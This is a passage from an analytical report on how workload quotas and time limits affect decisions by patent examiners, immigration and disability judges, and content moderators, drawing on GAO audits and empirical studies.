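In February 2010 the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, which provides a second test that doesn't involve promotions. Frakes and Wasserman compared the two years before the change with the two years after and found that the share of secondary patents passing the European test rose by 9.1 percentage points. For active ingredients they again found almost no change, though with a wide margin of error.

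Because everyone got the extra hours at once, there was no control group, and anything else that changed at either office around 2010 could have affected the result. The researchers also dated patents by when the office issued them. Examiners must have done much of the work on the earliest ones before the extra hours began, so an immediate improvement is slightly surprising. The size of the gain is also doubtful, because two hours is roughly a tenth of these examiners' allotment, yet the gain is nearly as large as the one associated with 50 percent more time in the comparison of grades. The 2010 result is better evidence that more time helps than of how much it helps.

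The same study extends the evidence on grant rates to 2017 with a larger set of nearly 360,000 drug applications, in which examiners again granted a higher share after each promotion. Some of the additional invalid patents therefore probably came from applications that examiners with more time would have rejected outright.

### Is a light review good enough?

In 2001 the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued that patent examiners should not get much more time. As Frakes and Wasserman summarise his argument, owners license or sue over so few patents that it is cheaper for courts to examine those few in depth than for examiners to study every application thoroughly. If most wrongly granted patents are never used and harm nobody, a long search for errors is mostly wasted.

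Frakes and Wasserman reply with a calculation for secondary drug patents. Giving examiners 50 percent more time on about 23,400 applications a year would take about 225,000 hours, or 9.6 hours per application, and cost roughly $20 million. Patents granted by grade 14 examiners ended up in court far more often than those granted by grade 11 examiners. From this, they estimate that the extra time would reduce lawsuits by 58 percent, preventing 326 court challenges a year, with each patent in each lawsuit counted separately. At about $135,000 per challenge, that would save $44 million.

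This part of the reply depends heavily on the estimate that lawsuits would fall by 58 percent. The study's other main estimate is that the extra time would prevent about 10 invalid patents in every 100. For both estimates to hold, those 10 would have to attract more than half of all the lawsuits, unless narrower claims also made the remaining patents less likely to end up in court. If lawsuits fell by only 10 percent, the savings would be $7.6 million, which would not cover the cost. Lawsuits would have to fall by about 26 percent to break even.

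The argument from drug prices is stronger. An invalid secondary patent can keep cheaper generic versions off the market after the main patent expires. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that one year of more careful examination would bring generic competition forward by a total of 37 years, spread over many drugs. They halve this to 18.5 years because courts would have struck down some of the patents anyway. The benefits then cover the cost of the extra examination if a year of earlier competition for one drug is worth at least $1.08 million to society. Even if courts would have prevented nine tenths of the delay instead of half, the threshold would rise to about $5.4 million, and the savings on a widely used drug could easily exceed that.

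Lemley's argument may still hold for most other inventions. Owners of these secondary drug patents go to court nearly 100 times as often as owners of typical patents, so a wrong approval is unusually likely to cost someone money. A patent office could reasonably accept more errors when reviewing fishing lures than when reviewing drug capsules, provided it admits that its approvals of fishing lures are less reliable.

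### What examiners told the auditors

In 2019, after the period these studies cover, the office reassessed examiners' hours and raised them by about 9 percent on average. It told GAO that the number of decisions its quality reviewers found to break the legal requirements then fell 27 percent, from 2,708 in fiscal 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal 2023. This fits the earlier research, but GAO concluded that the office had not rigorously evaluated the effect of the extra time. The count also depends on how many decisions the reviewers check.

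For the 2025 audit, GAO held focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. In most groups, examiners said they often did not finish a thorough search of the prior art. They could ask for extra time but found it hard to get, and one called asking "a cardinal sin". Examiners have an interest in a lighter workload, so these complaints alone would be weak evidence, but they match the earlier finding that examiners with fewer hours search less.

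Examiners also said that some applicants take advantage of the count system by filing vague claims, waiting for the rejection and then rewriting nearly everything. The examiner must then review what is in effect a new application, but earns far fewer counts for the later steps. One examiner reported getting four hours for a final rejection, which was too little to examine a whole new set of claims. An office that sets a fixed amount of time for each stage should expect the people it reviews to move the hard work to the stage with the least time.

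Officials replied that more time brings diminishing returns and that applicants seemed satisfied with the quality. But applicants are poor judges of whether examiners grant too many patents, since a wrongly granted patent is one they asked for. Bloomberg Government's article on the audit, *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025), reported that the office acknowledged that balancing quality, time and cost is difficult.

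The office's own quality scores could not settle the matter. To rate a senior examiner, a supervisor reviewed at least eight of her decisions a year, and the office calculated

error rate = reviewed decisions with a clear error / all decisions she issued

The office calculated an examiner's error rate by dividing the errors her supervisor found by all the decisions she issued, which average about 140 a year. If all eight decisions the supervisor reviewed contained a clear error, her rate was 8/140, or 5.7 percent, and she passed because the limit was 6.49 percent. Dividing by the number of decisions reviewed, the usual method, would give 100 percent. GAO also found that supervisors did not have to choose cases at random, could leave errors out of the score, and counted several errors in one decision as one. An examiner could therefore get a good score without the supervisor learning much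 about her work.

### The fiscal 2026 plan

USPTO's official slides *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) describe the performance standards that the office introduced in October 2025. The standards include a *position factor*, which converts the standard hours for an application into the hours for a particular grade. Grade 12 has a factor of 1.0. The new standards raised the factor for grade 15, the most senior examiners, from 1.35 to 1.45, which the office describes as a return to the arrangement before fiscal 2020. They also raised the output that every examiner needs for a passing rating from 95 to 100 percent of their goal.

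For an application with a standard allotment of 27 hours, a grade 15 examiner gets 27/1.35 = 20.0 hours at factor 1.35 and 27/1.45 = 18.6 hours at factor 1.45. Under the old passing standard, she could spend 20.0/0.95 = 21.1 hours on each such application at factor 1.35 and still pass. The full effect depends on the rating she is aiming for.

| Examiner and target | Hours in fiscal 2025 | Hours in fiscal 2026 | Cut |
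|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 15, passing rating | 21.1 | 18.6 | 12% |
| Grade 15, exactly 100% of goal | 20.0 | 18.6 | 7% |
| Grade 15, top rating (110%) | 18.2 | 16.9 | 7% |
| Grade 14, passing rating | 21.1 | 20.0 | 5% |

In fiscal 2025, examiners spent about 77 percent of their working time on examination, or about 1,600 hours a year for a full-time examiner. A grade 15 examiner who aims only to pass must therefore finish about 86 such applications a year instead of 76.

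In the 2014 study, the closest comparison to a 12 percent cut is the promotion from grade 12 to grade 13, which cut hours by 13 percent without changing who could sign decisions. Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates then rose by between 1.4 and 3.8 percentage points, depending on the method. If grade 15 examiners respond in the same way, they might grant one to four more patents per 100 applications. This is only a rough estimate because the main analysis left out grade 15, the data are more than a decade old, and examiners who already exceed their goals may feel little pressure from a higher passing standard.

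The plan also changed the credit for particular tasks. Examiners had received an extra hour for each interview with an applicant, but the plan generally limited this to one interview per round of examination. They also now received an extra hour for considering the applicant's own list of prior art only if it had at least 50 references, whereas ten pages had been enough before.

Some of this time may have contributed little to the decisions. In an earlier trial that GAO describes, the office had one group of examiners decide first and read the applicant's list of references afterwards. According to preliminary results, about 93 percent of them kept their original decision. Yet reading the list took examiners three to four hours for about 41 percent of the applications with more than 100 references.

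To protect quality, the office doubled the number of detailed reviews per examiner to at least four a quarter and had supervisors check every first decision by senior examiners before it goes out. These measures could offset some of the lost time. But if the office kept its old error formula, an examiner with clear errors in nine of sixteen reviewed decisions would now score 6.4 percent and pass. An examiner with clear errors in all sixteen would score 11.4 percent and fail. The supervisors' check also applies at the stage where examiners already have the most time, and it doesn't cover the later rounds, when applicants rewrite their claims and examiners have only a few hours to respond.

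### The backlog and the complaints

The office adopted the plan while it was trying to reduce a record backlog. By April 2026 it had 776,995 applications awaiting a first decision, down from 837,928 in January 2025, according to IPO's *USPTO Reports Progress on Patent Application Backlog Reduction* (2026). For the first time in nearly a decade, examiners were issuing first decisions faster than new applications arrived. In a USPTO announcement, director John Squires said that cutting the wait by one week raises an American company's value by about $35,000 on average. He also promised more AI tools for examiners.

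GAO published a second audit, *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*, in November 2026. By August the backlog had fallen further, to about 756,000 applications, but applicants were waiting 11 percent longer for a final decision than in January 2025. The backlog includes only applications that have not had a first decision, so examiners can reduce it while unfinished cases pile up at later stages, and the count system gives them a reason to do so. The office had also been clearing its oldest applications, which could by itself lengthen the average wait for a while.

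Examiners and others told GAO that higher output requirements and less training could lower quality and drive more people to leave. The share of examiners leaving each year had already risen from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025. The auditors thought the office was unlikely to reach its goal of fewer than 599,000 waiting applications before 2031 unless attrition fell. If experienced examiners leave because of the workload, the office loses expertise as well as hours of review. Examiners also have less say than before because the office ended union representation for patent staff, as Mondaq's *What Do Policy Changes At The USPTO Mean For Patent Prosecution* explains.

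The office has since reversed part of the plan. In December 2026 it again gave examiners credit for additional interviews, according to an internal announcement described in *Patent Examiners Again Receive Credit For Extra Interviews* (Kass, 2026). It also hopes that AI can make up for the lack of time. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year. That forecast is about how long applicants wait, not how long examiners get for each decision. The office had already added AI features to its search system, but in surveys that GAO cites, examiners said the tools available at the time made examination take longer. The office had not checked whether the tools helped examiners find better prior art.

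Grant rates by grade would show the plan's effect on decisions better than the backlog or the complaints would. Grades 14 and 15 had the same position factor until October 2025, and both now face the higher passing standard and the new checks on first decisions, but only grade 15 got the higher factor. If its grant rate rose more than grade 14's in the same technologies, the 7 percent cut in hours would be the likely reason. Grade 14 would serve as the control group that the 2010 test lacked. To detect a difference of three percentage points, the office would need roughly 7,300 applications from each grade before the change and another 7,300 after it, plus somewhat more because one examiner's decisions tend to resemble each other. To find out whether the additional grants were mistakes, it would then have to compare a sample of the granted patents with European decisions or have other examiners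 review them blind.

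## Does a quota change decisions? The evidence from immigration and benefits judges

The patent office gives examiners less time per application each time it promotes them, so researchers can compare an examiner's decisions before and after each cut. American immigration and disability judges have also worked to numerical goals, but the government usually set those goals for everyone at once, and often changed the law or replaced judges in the same years. Outcomes shifted, but it is much harder to establish how much of the shift the goals caused.

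Immigration judges decide whether people the government wants to deport may stay, for example because they qualify for asylum. They work for the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which is part of the Justice Department, not the independent judiciary. Either side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals in the same office, and an immigrant who loses there can go to a federal court of appeals. A Board member does much the same job as the reviewers described earlier, because she gets a finished decision and the evidence, and can simply let the decision stand.

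### Streamlining the Board

The Board received fewer than 3,000 appeals and motions in 1984 and more than 28,000 in 1998, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). In 1999 the Justice Department limited the use of three-member panels and let a single member affirm some decisions without writing an opinion. In 2002 it required single members to do so in those cases, changing "may" to "shall".

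The duty applied when the member found that the result was correct, that any errors were harmless, and that the issues were either settled by precedent or too minor to deserve a written opinion. She did not have to explain any of these findings, so an affirmance looked the same whether she had read for two hours or two minutes.

Alongside the 2002 reform, the department cut the Board's authorised size from 23 members to 11. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a federal appeals court noted that the member who rejected Albathani's appeal had decided more than 50 cases on one day in October 2002. That is about one every ten minutes over a nine-hour day. An average reader can read about 2,400 words in ten minutes, but the record in an immigration case can run to hundreds of pages. The court still upheld the procedure because a fast pace did not prove that the member had skipped the review. Staff lawyers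 also work on cases before a member signs, and their time counts if the purpose of the review is to catch errors.

One of the department's four aims in 1999 was to decide individual cases correctly. The office cites a 50 percent rise in productivity in fiscal 2001 and a favourable assessment by an outside auditor as evidence of success. The productivity figure measures how many cases members decided, so it would have risen just as much if they had started affirming decisions without reading them.

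Even the Board's figures on speed were unreliable. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2012 that the office began counting at different points for different kinds of review. By the office's method, an appeal took an average of 54 days with one member and 76 with three. The averages from beginning to end were 372 and 361 days. These figures mostly measure waiting, so a manager could have learned little from them about time per decision even if the office had calculated them properly.

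### Fewer wins at the Board

In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed 126,000 Board decisions over six years. They found that asylum seekers' success rate at the Board fell by more than half after the 2002 reform.

The fall fits the idea that hurried reviewers let errors through, since a member who has ten minutes and no duty to give reasons is likely to affirm more decisions. But the department also changed who sat on the Board. Peter Levinson, a former congressional lawyer, examined the members' voting records in 2004 and found that those who lost their seats had tended to side with immigrants more often than those who stayed. A smaller, stricter Board would have produced fewer wins for immigrants even with unlimited time.

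The mix of cases may also have changed. A Board trying to reduce a backlog quickly has reason to start with the weakest appeals, which would lower the success rate for a while without any member becoming less careful. Comparing each remaining member's decisions before and after the reform, as Frakes and Wasserman did with patent examiners, would remove the effect of the departures. It would not remove the effects of a changed mix of cases or of pressure from the Attorney General, who had just shown that he could remove members. National success rates can't separate the effect of the faster pace from these other changes.

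### The overflow into the federal courts

After 2002, many more immigrants who lost at the Board took their cases to the regional federal courts of appeals, called *circuits*. The surge gave Bert Huang, a law professor, a much better test of how workload affects decisions. Most of the new cases went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. In *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), Huang reports that caseloads in those two circuits jumped by more than 40 percent, while the other circuits had a much smaller increase.

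Huang did not study the immigration cases themselves. He looked at ordinary civil appeals, such as contract and injury disputes, which the same judges had to decide in whatever time remained. If R is the share of civil appeals in which a circuit reverses the trial court, the effect of the surge is roughly

(R after − R before, in the flooded circuits) − (R after − R before, in the others)

The second bracket removes any change that affected the whole country. In a hypothetical case where the reversal rate fell from 15 to 11 percent in the flooded circuits and from 15 to 14 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be −3 percentage points. Huang found that, in cases unrelated to immigration, the two flooded circuits began to reverse trial courts less often than the others.

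This design avoids most of the problems with the Board's figures. The Attorney General does not choose which federal judges keep their jobs, and a change in asylum law does not affect contract disputes. Its weakness is that only two circuits had the surge, so anything else that changed only in those two could have produced the same pattern. Businesses might also have settled strong appeals while waiting for an overloaded court, leaving weaker ones for the judges. A lower reversal rate also does not prove that judges made more mistakes, because some of the earlier reversals may have been wrong.

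These judges had no quota, so Huang's result is about workload in general. It also shows that one reviewing body can pass its capacity problem to the next. The Board saved time by affirming decisions quickly, and some of the burden fell on people with civil appeals in New York and California who had no dealings with the Board.

### Seven hundred completions a year

In March 2018 the office told immigration judges that, from October, they would need to complete at least 700 cases a year and keep their *remand rate* below 15 percent to be rated satisfactory. A remand is a case that the Board or a federal court sends back for another decision. The office suspended these measures in October 2021.

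A judge who spends 1,700 hours a year completing 700 cases has an average of about 2 hours and 26 minutes for each. Some cases take far less time, because a judge can order someone deported for missing a hearing. If 200 of the 700 cases end that way and take 15 minutes each, the judge has 3 hours and 18 minutes for each of the other 500. The same quota is therefore much harder to meet for a judge whose cases are mostly contested asylum claims than for one with many no-shows.

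The remand limit was a weak safeguard because it counted only errors that someone appealed and a higher body caught. A judge's score did not change if she wrongly ordered the deportation of someone who had no lawyer and did not appeal, or if she wrongly granted relief and the government did not appeal. Most appeals went to the Board, which also had reasons to decide quickly.

Denials at first rose while the quota was in force. According to TRAC, a data centre at Syracuse University, immigration judges denied about 55 percent of asylum claims in fiscal 2016 and about 72 percent in fiscal 2020. But the rate had been rising since around 2012, well before the quota. It then fell to about 63 percent in fiscal 2021, which ended just before the quota was suspended.

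Other changes in those years would also have raised denials. In June 2018, four months before the quota began, the Attorney General issued a decision that made it much harder to win asylum based on domestic or gang violence. A later Attorney General withdrew it in June 2021. The department also hired hundreds of new judges, and the pandemic closed many courts and changed which cases went forward. The quota applied to every judge from the same day, so there was no comparison group. Its effect on asylum outcomes can't be separated from these changes in law and personnel, and no study seems to have isolated it.

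A partial test may be possible by comparing judges in the same court. In October 2018, a judge who completed 450 cases a year had to speed up to meet the quota, while one who already completed more than 700 did not. Both worked under the same new law, so if the quota itself changed decisions, the slower judge's denial rate should have changed more. However, slow judges may respond differently from fast ones to a change in the law, and newly hired judges have no earlier record to compare.

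These influences will be no easier to separate for the years since 2025. The department has dismissed many immigration judges and approved the use of military lawyers as temporary judges. The law has also changed again. *Immigration Judges Now Have Authority to Dismiss Asylum Claims Without Hearings* (Pena, 2026) reports a Board decision that lets judges deny asylum without a full hearing. If denials rise after that decision, it may be partly because denying a claim has become quicker and partly because judges never hear evidence that would have changed their minds.

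### More cases from fewer members

The Board had grown back to 28 authorised members by 2024, and in April 2025 the Attorney General cut it to 15. In the interim rule of February 2026, the Executive Office for Immigration Review argues that a larger Board had not worked faster. It reports that 28 members completed 8,405 cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2025, while 10 to 13 members, with six temporary ones, completed 11,473 in the fourth quarter.

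The table converts these totals into a pace, assuming 62 working days in a quarter and eight hours of casework a day. The last row shows the pace 15 members would need to decide all 169,538 appeals that arrived in fiscal 2026. That count comes from The Rio Times' *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days* (2026), an article that the paper's automated newsroom based on official statistics.

| Period | Members | Cases per member per day | Most member time per case |
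|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 28 | 4.8 | 99 minutes |
| July–September 2025 | 16–19 | 10–12 | 41–49 minutes |
| All appeals received in fiscal 2026 | 15 | 46 | 11 minutes |

Output per member at least doubled within a year. Part of the increase may have come from better management or from choosing simpler cases. The office doesn't describe the mix of cases or report whether outcomes changed.

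Even at the faster pace, the Board's backlog grew from 202,946 appeals at the end of fiscal 2025 to 325,774 a year later. Gazeta News' *Nova regra muda prazos na corte de imigração dos EUA* (2026) also gives the later figure. If the counts are consistent, the Board completed about 46,700 appeals that year and received 3.6 for each one it completed. To keep up by speed alone, members would have had to return to the pace that the court noted in 2002.

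### Dismissal by default

Before the interim rule, the Board had to consider the merits of an appeal unless it fell into a narrow category, such as appeals filed too late. Under the interim rule, a single member would dismiss nearly every appeal within 15 days, and the immigration judge's decision would stand. The Board would consider the merits only if a majority of its permanent members voted to do so within 10 days of filing. Most people would also have 10 days instead of 30 to appeal, and would lose the right to raise any argument they left out of the first notice.

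The office's main evidence that little would be lost is that the Board sustained only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits, or about one in 450, between October 2023 and mid-September 2025. But that count leaves out remands, which can give an immigrant another chance to win. Even a complete count, like any override rate, would not show how many decisions were wrong. If members were short of time in those years, their low reversal rate is a poor reason to give appeals even less time.

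The voting requirement also limits how many appeals the Board can accept, however strong they are. Former judges and Board members told the court that roughly 400 appeals arrive each day. A member who spends half an hour on each case before voting can consider 16 in an eight-hour day, or 4 percent of the day's appeals, if she does nothing else. The rule was meant to free members to work on the backlog, so the real share would have to be much smaller.

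The interim rule is also inconsistent about what a member does before dismissing an appeal. Under the regulation's text, she dismisses it "without further consideration" unless she refers it to the full Board. In a footnote, the office promises that the Board will consider the entire record and reach an independent decision. The Board would not normally have a hearing transcript at that stage, because the office would prepare one only after the Board accepted the case.

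Five legal-aid organisations sued. In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that ten calendar days contain at most eight working days and often only five or six. In that time, a clerk would have to register the appeal and check it for technical errors, a staff lawyer would have to study the record and recommend a result, and a Board member would have to decide whether to refer it. The full Board would then have to deliberate and vote. With 400 appeals a day, the judge concluded, the "overwhelming majority" would receive "no meaningful consideration".

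On 8 March 2026, the day before the rule was due to take effect, he struck down the dismissal default, the shorter deadline and the loss of unraised arguments. He did so because the department had adopted them without first inviting public comment. He did not decide whether the law allows the Board to dismiss most appeals this way.

After considering the comments, the department published a final rule on 17 November 2026, with what the rule's abstract calls "minor changes", according to NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). The rule applies to decisions that immigration judges issue from 17 December. The department maintains that taking comments has cured the defect, as La Opinión's *El DOJ revive el plazo de 10 días para apelar deportaciones* (2026) reports. Under the rule, a single member again dismisses most appeals within 15 days unless the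 full Board votes to take them.

The Executive Office for Immigration Review did not expect the interim rule to significantly increase petitions to the federal courts. It reasoned that people who would have challenged an adverse Board decision will challenge the dismissal instead, though it conceded that faster decisions could mean more petitions each year. That expectation may be wrong, because immigrants who lost went to court far more often after the Board's review became brief in 2002. If petitions rise like that again, researchers could use Huang's method to test whether the busiest circuits reverse fewer unrelated cases, as they did before.

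### Disability judges and the goal of 500 to 700

The Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who can't work because of a disability. If the agency refuses a claim, the applicant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency employee with more job security than an immigration judge. In 2007, facing a large backlog, the agency's chief judge asked each administrative law judge to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year. A judge who works 1,700 hours a year would have 2.4 to 3.4 hours per case.

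In these cases, an approval usually takes less work than a denial. The judge can approve a strong claim on the papers without holding a hearing, and claimants who get what they asked for don't appeal. If she denies the claim, she has to explain why she rejected the claimant's medical evidence, because a lawyer may look for mistakes in her reasoning.

Suppose an approval takes two hours and a denial five. A judge who issues N decisions in 1,700 hours and approves a share g of them must satisfy

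2g + 5(1 − g) = 1,700 / N

At 500 decisions, g is 53 percent, so she has to approve at least 53 percent of the claims. At 700 she has to approve at least 86 percent, and at 850 she has no time to deny anyone. The hours are invented, and a real judge can also write shorter denials, work longer or miss the goal. But the example shows how a target for the number of decisions can also restrict their outcomes.

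The judges' union made a similar complaint in court, arguing that the goal had become a quota that pushed judges towards approving claims. In 2015 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit as a dispute over working conditions, which belongs in a separate process for federal employees. No court therefore tested whether the union was right.

Some judges far exceeded the goal and approved almost everyone. The best known is David Daugherty of Huntington, West Virginia. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2011 that he had decided 1,284 cases in the previous fiscal year and denied benefits in four of them. That is 79 minutes per case in a 1,700-hour working year. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to taking illegal payments from a lawyer whose clients he had approved. His record is good evidence that high output can hide worthless review. Because of the payments, though, it doesn't tell us much about whether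 a production goal causes such review by pushing judges toward approval, the easier outcome.

The agency had reason to tolerate such judges for years, because they reduced the backlog. It later capped the cases it would assign to each judge at 1,200 a year, then lowered the cap. A judge with 1,200 cases a year has 85 minutes for each, so the first cap could limit only the judges with the most extreme output. Around the same time, the agency began checking samples of approvals before paying them and examining the work of judges with unusual records.

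Between 2008 and 2014, the share of claims that judges approved fell by more than ten percentage points, although the goal of 500 to 700 decisions a year remained. Closer supervision is one likely reason. Another is that many people applied after losing their jobs in the recession, and their claims may have been weaker on average. The agency introduced the cap and the checks so close together that national approval rates can't show what either one did.

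Retirements offer a better way to study workload. When a judge retires, her colleagues inherit cases for reasons unrelated to how fast or how generously they decide, so researchers can avoid comparing judges who chose to work fast with judges who didn't. Shumway and Wilson used retirements among Social Security judges in *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions* (2022). But losing a colleague can disrupt an office in other ways, and a sudden rise in caseload is not the same as a permanent goal.

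### Do hurried officials choose the easiest outcome?

One explanation that could cover all these bodies is that officials who are short of time move towards whichever outcome takes the least work to justify. That would be a grant in one office and a refusal in another, depending on what the rules require officials to write.

| Officials | Least work to justify | What changed | Other possible causes |
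|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Grant | More grants as hours fell | Experience, lighter supervision |
| Federal appeals judges | Affirm | Fewer reversals in the two flooded circuits | Other changes in those circuits |
| Board members after 2002 | Affirm | Fewer wins for asylum seekers | Departure of members who favoured immigrants |
| Immigration judges after 2018 | Unclear | More denials | New law, new judges, an earlier trend |
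| Disability judges after 2007 | Approve | Some fast judges approved nearly everyone, but overall approvals later fell | Bribery in the best-known case, closer supervision, weaker claims |

The idea that officials under pressure choose the decision that takes the least work best fits the evidence on patent examiners and federal appeals judges, which is also the strongest evidence on workload. Hurried examiners granted patents more often, and overloaded appeals judges reversed trial judges less often. Both results fit because an examiner has to set out grounds for refusing a patent, and an appeals court has to explain what the trial judge got wrong before reversing. If pressure simply made officials more generous, or harsher, only one of these results would be expected.

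The idea that a quota favors the easier decision is much less useful for immigration judges, because they can announce either result orally at the end of a hearing, and either may lead to an appeal, by the immigrant after a denial or by the government after a grant. Ordering someone deported for missing the hearing is certainly quick, but that doesn't help predict how a judge will lean when both sides have turned up. Inferring that denials must have been easier because they rose would make the explanation fit any result. To avoid this, a researcher would have to time similar cases with different outcomes before the quota begins, and write down which outcome should increase.

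The explanation gives a clear prediction for disability judges, but the national figures moved in the opposite direction. It could still hold if we count more than the work of writing the decision. Once supervisors start examining judges who approve too many claims, each approval carries a risk of extra work later, which may lead judges to deny more claims. This is plausible, and managers should keep it in mind when choosing which verdicts to check. But it also makes the explanation harder to disprove, because one can always attribute an unexpected result to some unmeasured worry.

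The Board's new rule offers a cleaner test, because the government can also appeal when an immigration judge lets someone stay, and dismissing its appeal takes as little work as dismissing an immigrant's. If members mainly do whatever takes the least work, both sides should win much less often than before. If only the immigrants' success rate falls, policy or the selection of members is the more likely cause. The office could settle much of this by publishing how often the full Board votes to accept an appeal from each side.

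## Judging a content moderation or data-labelling queue

Content moderators check whether posts, photos and videos break a social media platform's rules, and most of them work for outside contractors. Some have decided 700 posts in one shift, whereas an American immigration judge who had to complete 700 cases a year had about two and a half hours for each. Moderators' managers often track both speed and accuracy, so an auditor will usually find figures for both, but the accuracy figure is harder to interpret than it looks.

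### One post's path through the queue

A post enters the queue when a user reports it or software flags it. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) describes how this worked at Facebook. In early 2020, software flagged 88.8 percent of the hate speech that Facebook acted on, but only 15.6 percent of the bullying, before any user reported it. The system then routes the post by subject, language or urgency, so one moderator may see pornography all day and another threats in Russian. Moderators who didn't know a post's language used translation software.

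A clock starts when the moderator opens a post. At the Dublin contractor CPL, she could ignore the post, delete it, or mark it as disturbing, which put a warning over it. She also had to pick a reason from a long menu. A quality auditor later reviewed some of her decisions and marked an error if he disagreed with the decision or the reason. The user could also appeal.

Average handling time covers every post a moderator decides, but her accuracy score covers only the posts an auditor checks. If auditors check one post in twenty, spending an extra 20 seconds to avoid a mistake always counts against her speed but has only a one in twenty chance of being reflected in her accuracy score. Low accuracy can still get a moderator fired. Newton, a journalist who investigated a Facebook moderation site in Phoenix, reported that moderators there could lose their jobs over a handful of errors a week.

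### What a 50-second target allows

The best-documented time target comes from Sama, a contractor whose moderators in Nairobi reviewed Facebook posts from across sub-Saharan Africa. Perrigo (2022), in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, reported that Sama expected them to average 50 seconds per item and checked their times every week. Employees said the target could fall to 36 seconds or rise to 70, depending on workload and staffing. Neither affects how long a post takes to judge, so the target seems to reflect Sama's capacity more than the time moderators need.

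The table compares this with other moderators' accounts. Except for the two time targets and the 60–70 seconds, each time is the most a moderator could spend per item in eight hours of work without a break.

| Moderator or site | Time per item | Items in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| CPL, Dublin, pornography queue, from 2017 | Target of 30–60 seconds | 600–800 |
| CPL, same moderator with a backlog | 29 seconds | 1,000 |
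| CPL, Russian-language queue, first year | 6–8 minutes | 60–80 |
| CPL, same moderator after a move | 82 seconds | 350 |
| Sama, Nairobi, reported in 2022 | Target of 50 seconds | About 580 |
| Ethiopian moderator, around January 2022 | 60–70 seconds | 410–480 |

The CPL figures come from former moderators whom Barrett interviewed, and the last row is based on an account in Coda Story, a news outlet. Perrigo also saw performance reviews from Sama that compared moderators with their time targets, so the evidence on Sama doesn't depend on memory alone.

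In 2018 Facebook's vice president of operations wrote that reviewers did not have to evaluate any set number of posts. A spokesman for Meta, Facebook's parent company, told Perrigo that Meta asks contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they need. Sama did not answer questions about its targets. Meta's statement and the moderators' accounts may both be true, because a contractor can impose a target to keep a client that never asked for one. One Sama moderator said managers justified the pressure by telling him the client had noticed his high handling time. An auditor should get the targets from the company that employs the reviewers, since the client's policy may not mention any.

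When the time per decision is an average, moderators can save time on easy posts for hard ones, but a long video quickly uses up the time saved. A moderator who watches one two-hour video has about 37 seconds for each of the other 579 items in an eight-hour day. Facebook dealt with this in its guidelines by telling moderators to approve a video after watching the first 15 seconds if the title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and neither users nor software had flagged a specific moment. Meta said the guidelines let moderators use their judgment and avoid wasting time on long videos that don't appear to break any rules.

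A moderator who watches 15 seconds of a two-hour video sees 0.2 percent of it. Perrigo describes a two-hour video in which a speaker called people married to members of two Ethiopian ethnic groups traitors and made a coded call for ethnic cleansing. Facebook left the video up for at least three months after an Ethiopian group said it had reported it. The 15-second rule might explain the delay, but Perrigo doesn't establish that a moderator watched the opening and approved the video. Facebook may have lacked moderators who spoke the language, or nobody may have opened the report.

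There is little direct evidence that shorter handling times cause more moderation errors. Valera Zaicev, who handled the Russian-language queue at CPL, told Barrett that quality declined when his target rose from 60–80 items a day to 350, and that moderators under such pressure tended to leave up material that perhaps should have come down. But CPL had also moved him away from Facebook's own specialists, who had helped with difficult posts, and its auditors had begun checking his work more aggressively. His account fits the idea that hurried reviewers choose the option that takes the least work, but it doesn't show how much of the decline came from having less time rather than less help.

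A platform's own logs would have the same weakness as the radiology studies, because reviewers take longer on hard posts and also get them wrong more often. A trial with randomly assigned time limits would show more clearly how review time affects errors.

### Accuracy scores measure agreement

Sama expected moderators to make the right call at least 84 percent of the time. A call counted as right if a senior quality analyst agreed with the decision and, for removals, with the reason. If they disagreed, the analyst's view was final. Barrett reports that Facebook generally set its sites a goal of 98 percent, measured in much the same way.

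Suppose that a moderator decides correctly with probability a, the analyst with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. If they only choose between removing a post and leaving it up, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a moderator is right 90 percent of the time, the analyst checking the decisions is right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 86 percent of posts. Some of the disagreements counted as the moderator's errors are then the analyst's mistakes. But if both learned the same wrong reading of a rule, they will agree on the wrong decision every time that rule applies.

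In November 2018 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. If a moderator is wrong on 10 posts out of 100, an analyst who is always right will give her a score of at most 90. For her to score 98, the analyst would have to repeat at least eight of her ten mistakes. Two of the Dublin moderators said CPL dismissed them because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s, which is still better than Zuckerberg's figure. He may have counted errors differently or included harder posts, but anyone who sees a score of 95 or 98 should ask what it would be if an independent expert reviewed the same posts blind.

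Disputes can also change the score. A former moderator in Tampa estimated that he got about two thirds of his recorded errors overturned. At that rate, a moderator with 6 errors in 100 audited posts would go from 94 to 98 percent for the same decisions. The overturned errors may have been unfair, or the auditors may have grown tired of arguing. Another former moderator said that disputes between moderators and auditors in Tampa sometimes led to fist fights.

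A single score can also hide a useless reviewer. If 10 percent of the posts in a queue break the rules, a moderator who leaves up every post would agree with a perfect analyst 90 percent of the time and pass Sama's 84 percent target with a catch rate of zero. An auditor should therefore ask for the catch rate and the false override rate. Wrong reasons should be counted separately, because choosing "bullying" instead of "hate speech" may matter for statistics, but the post comes down either way.

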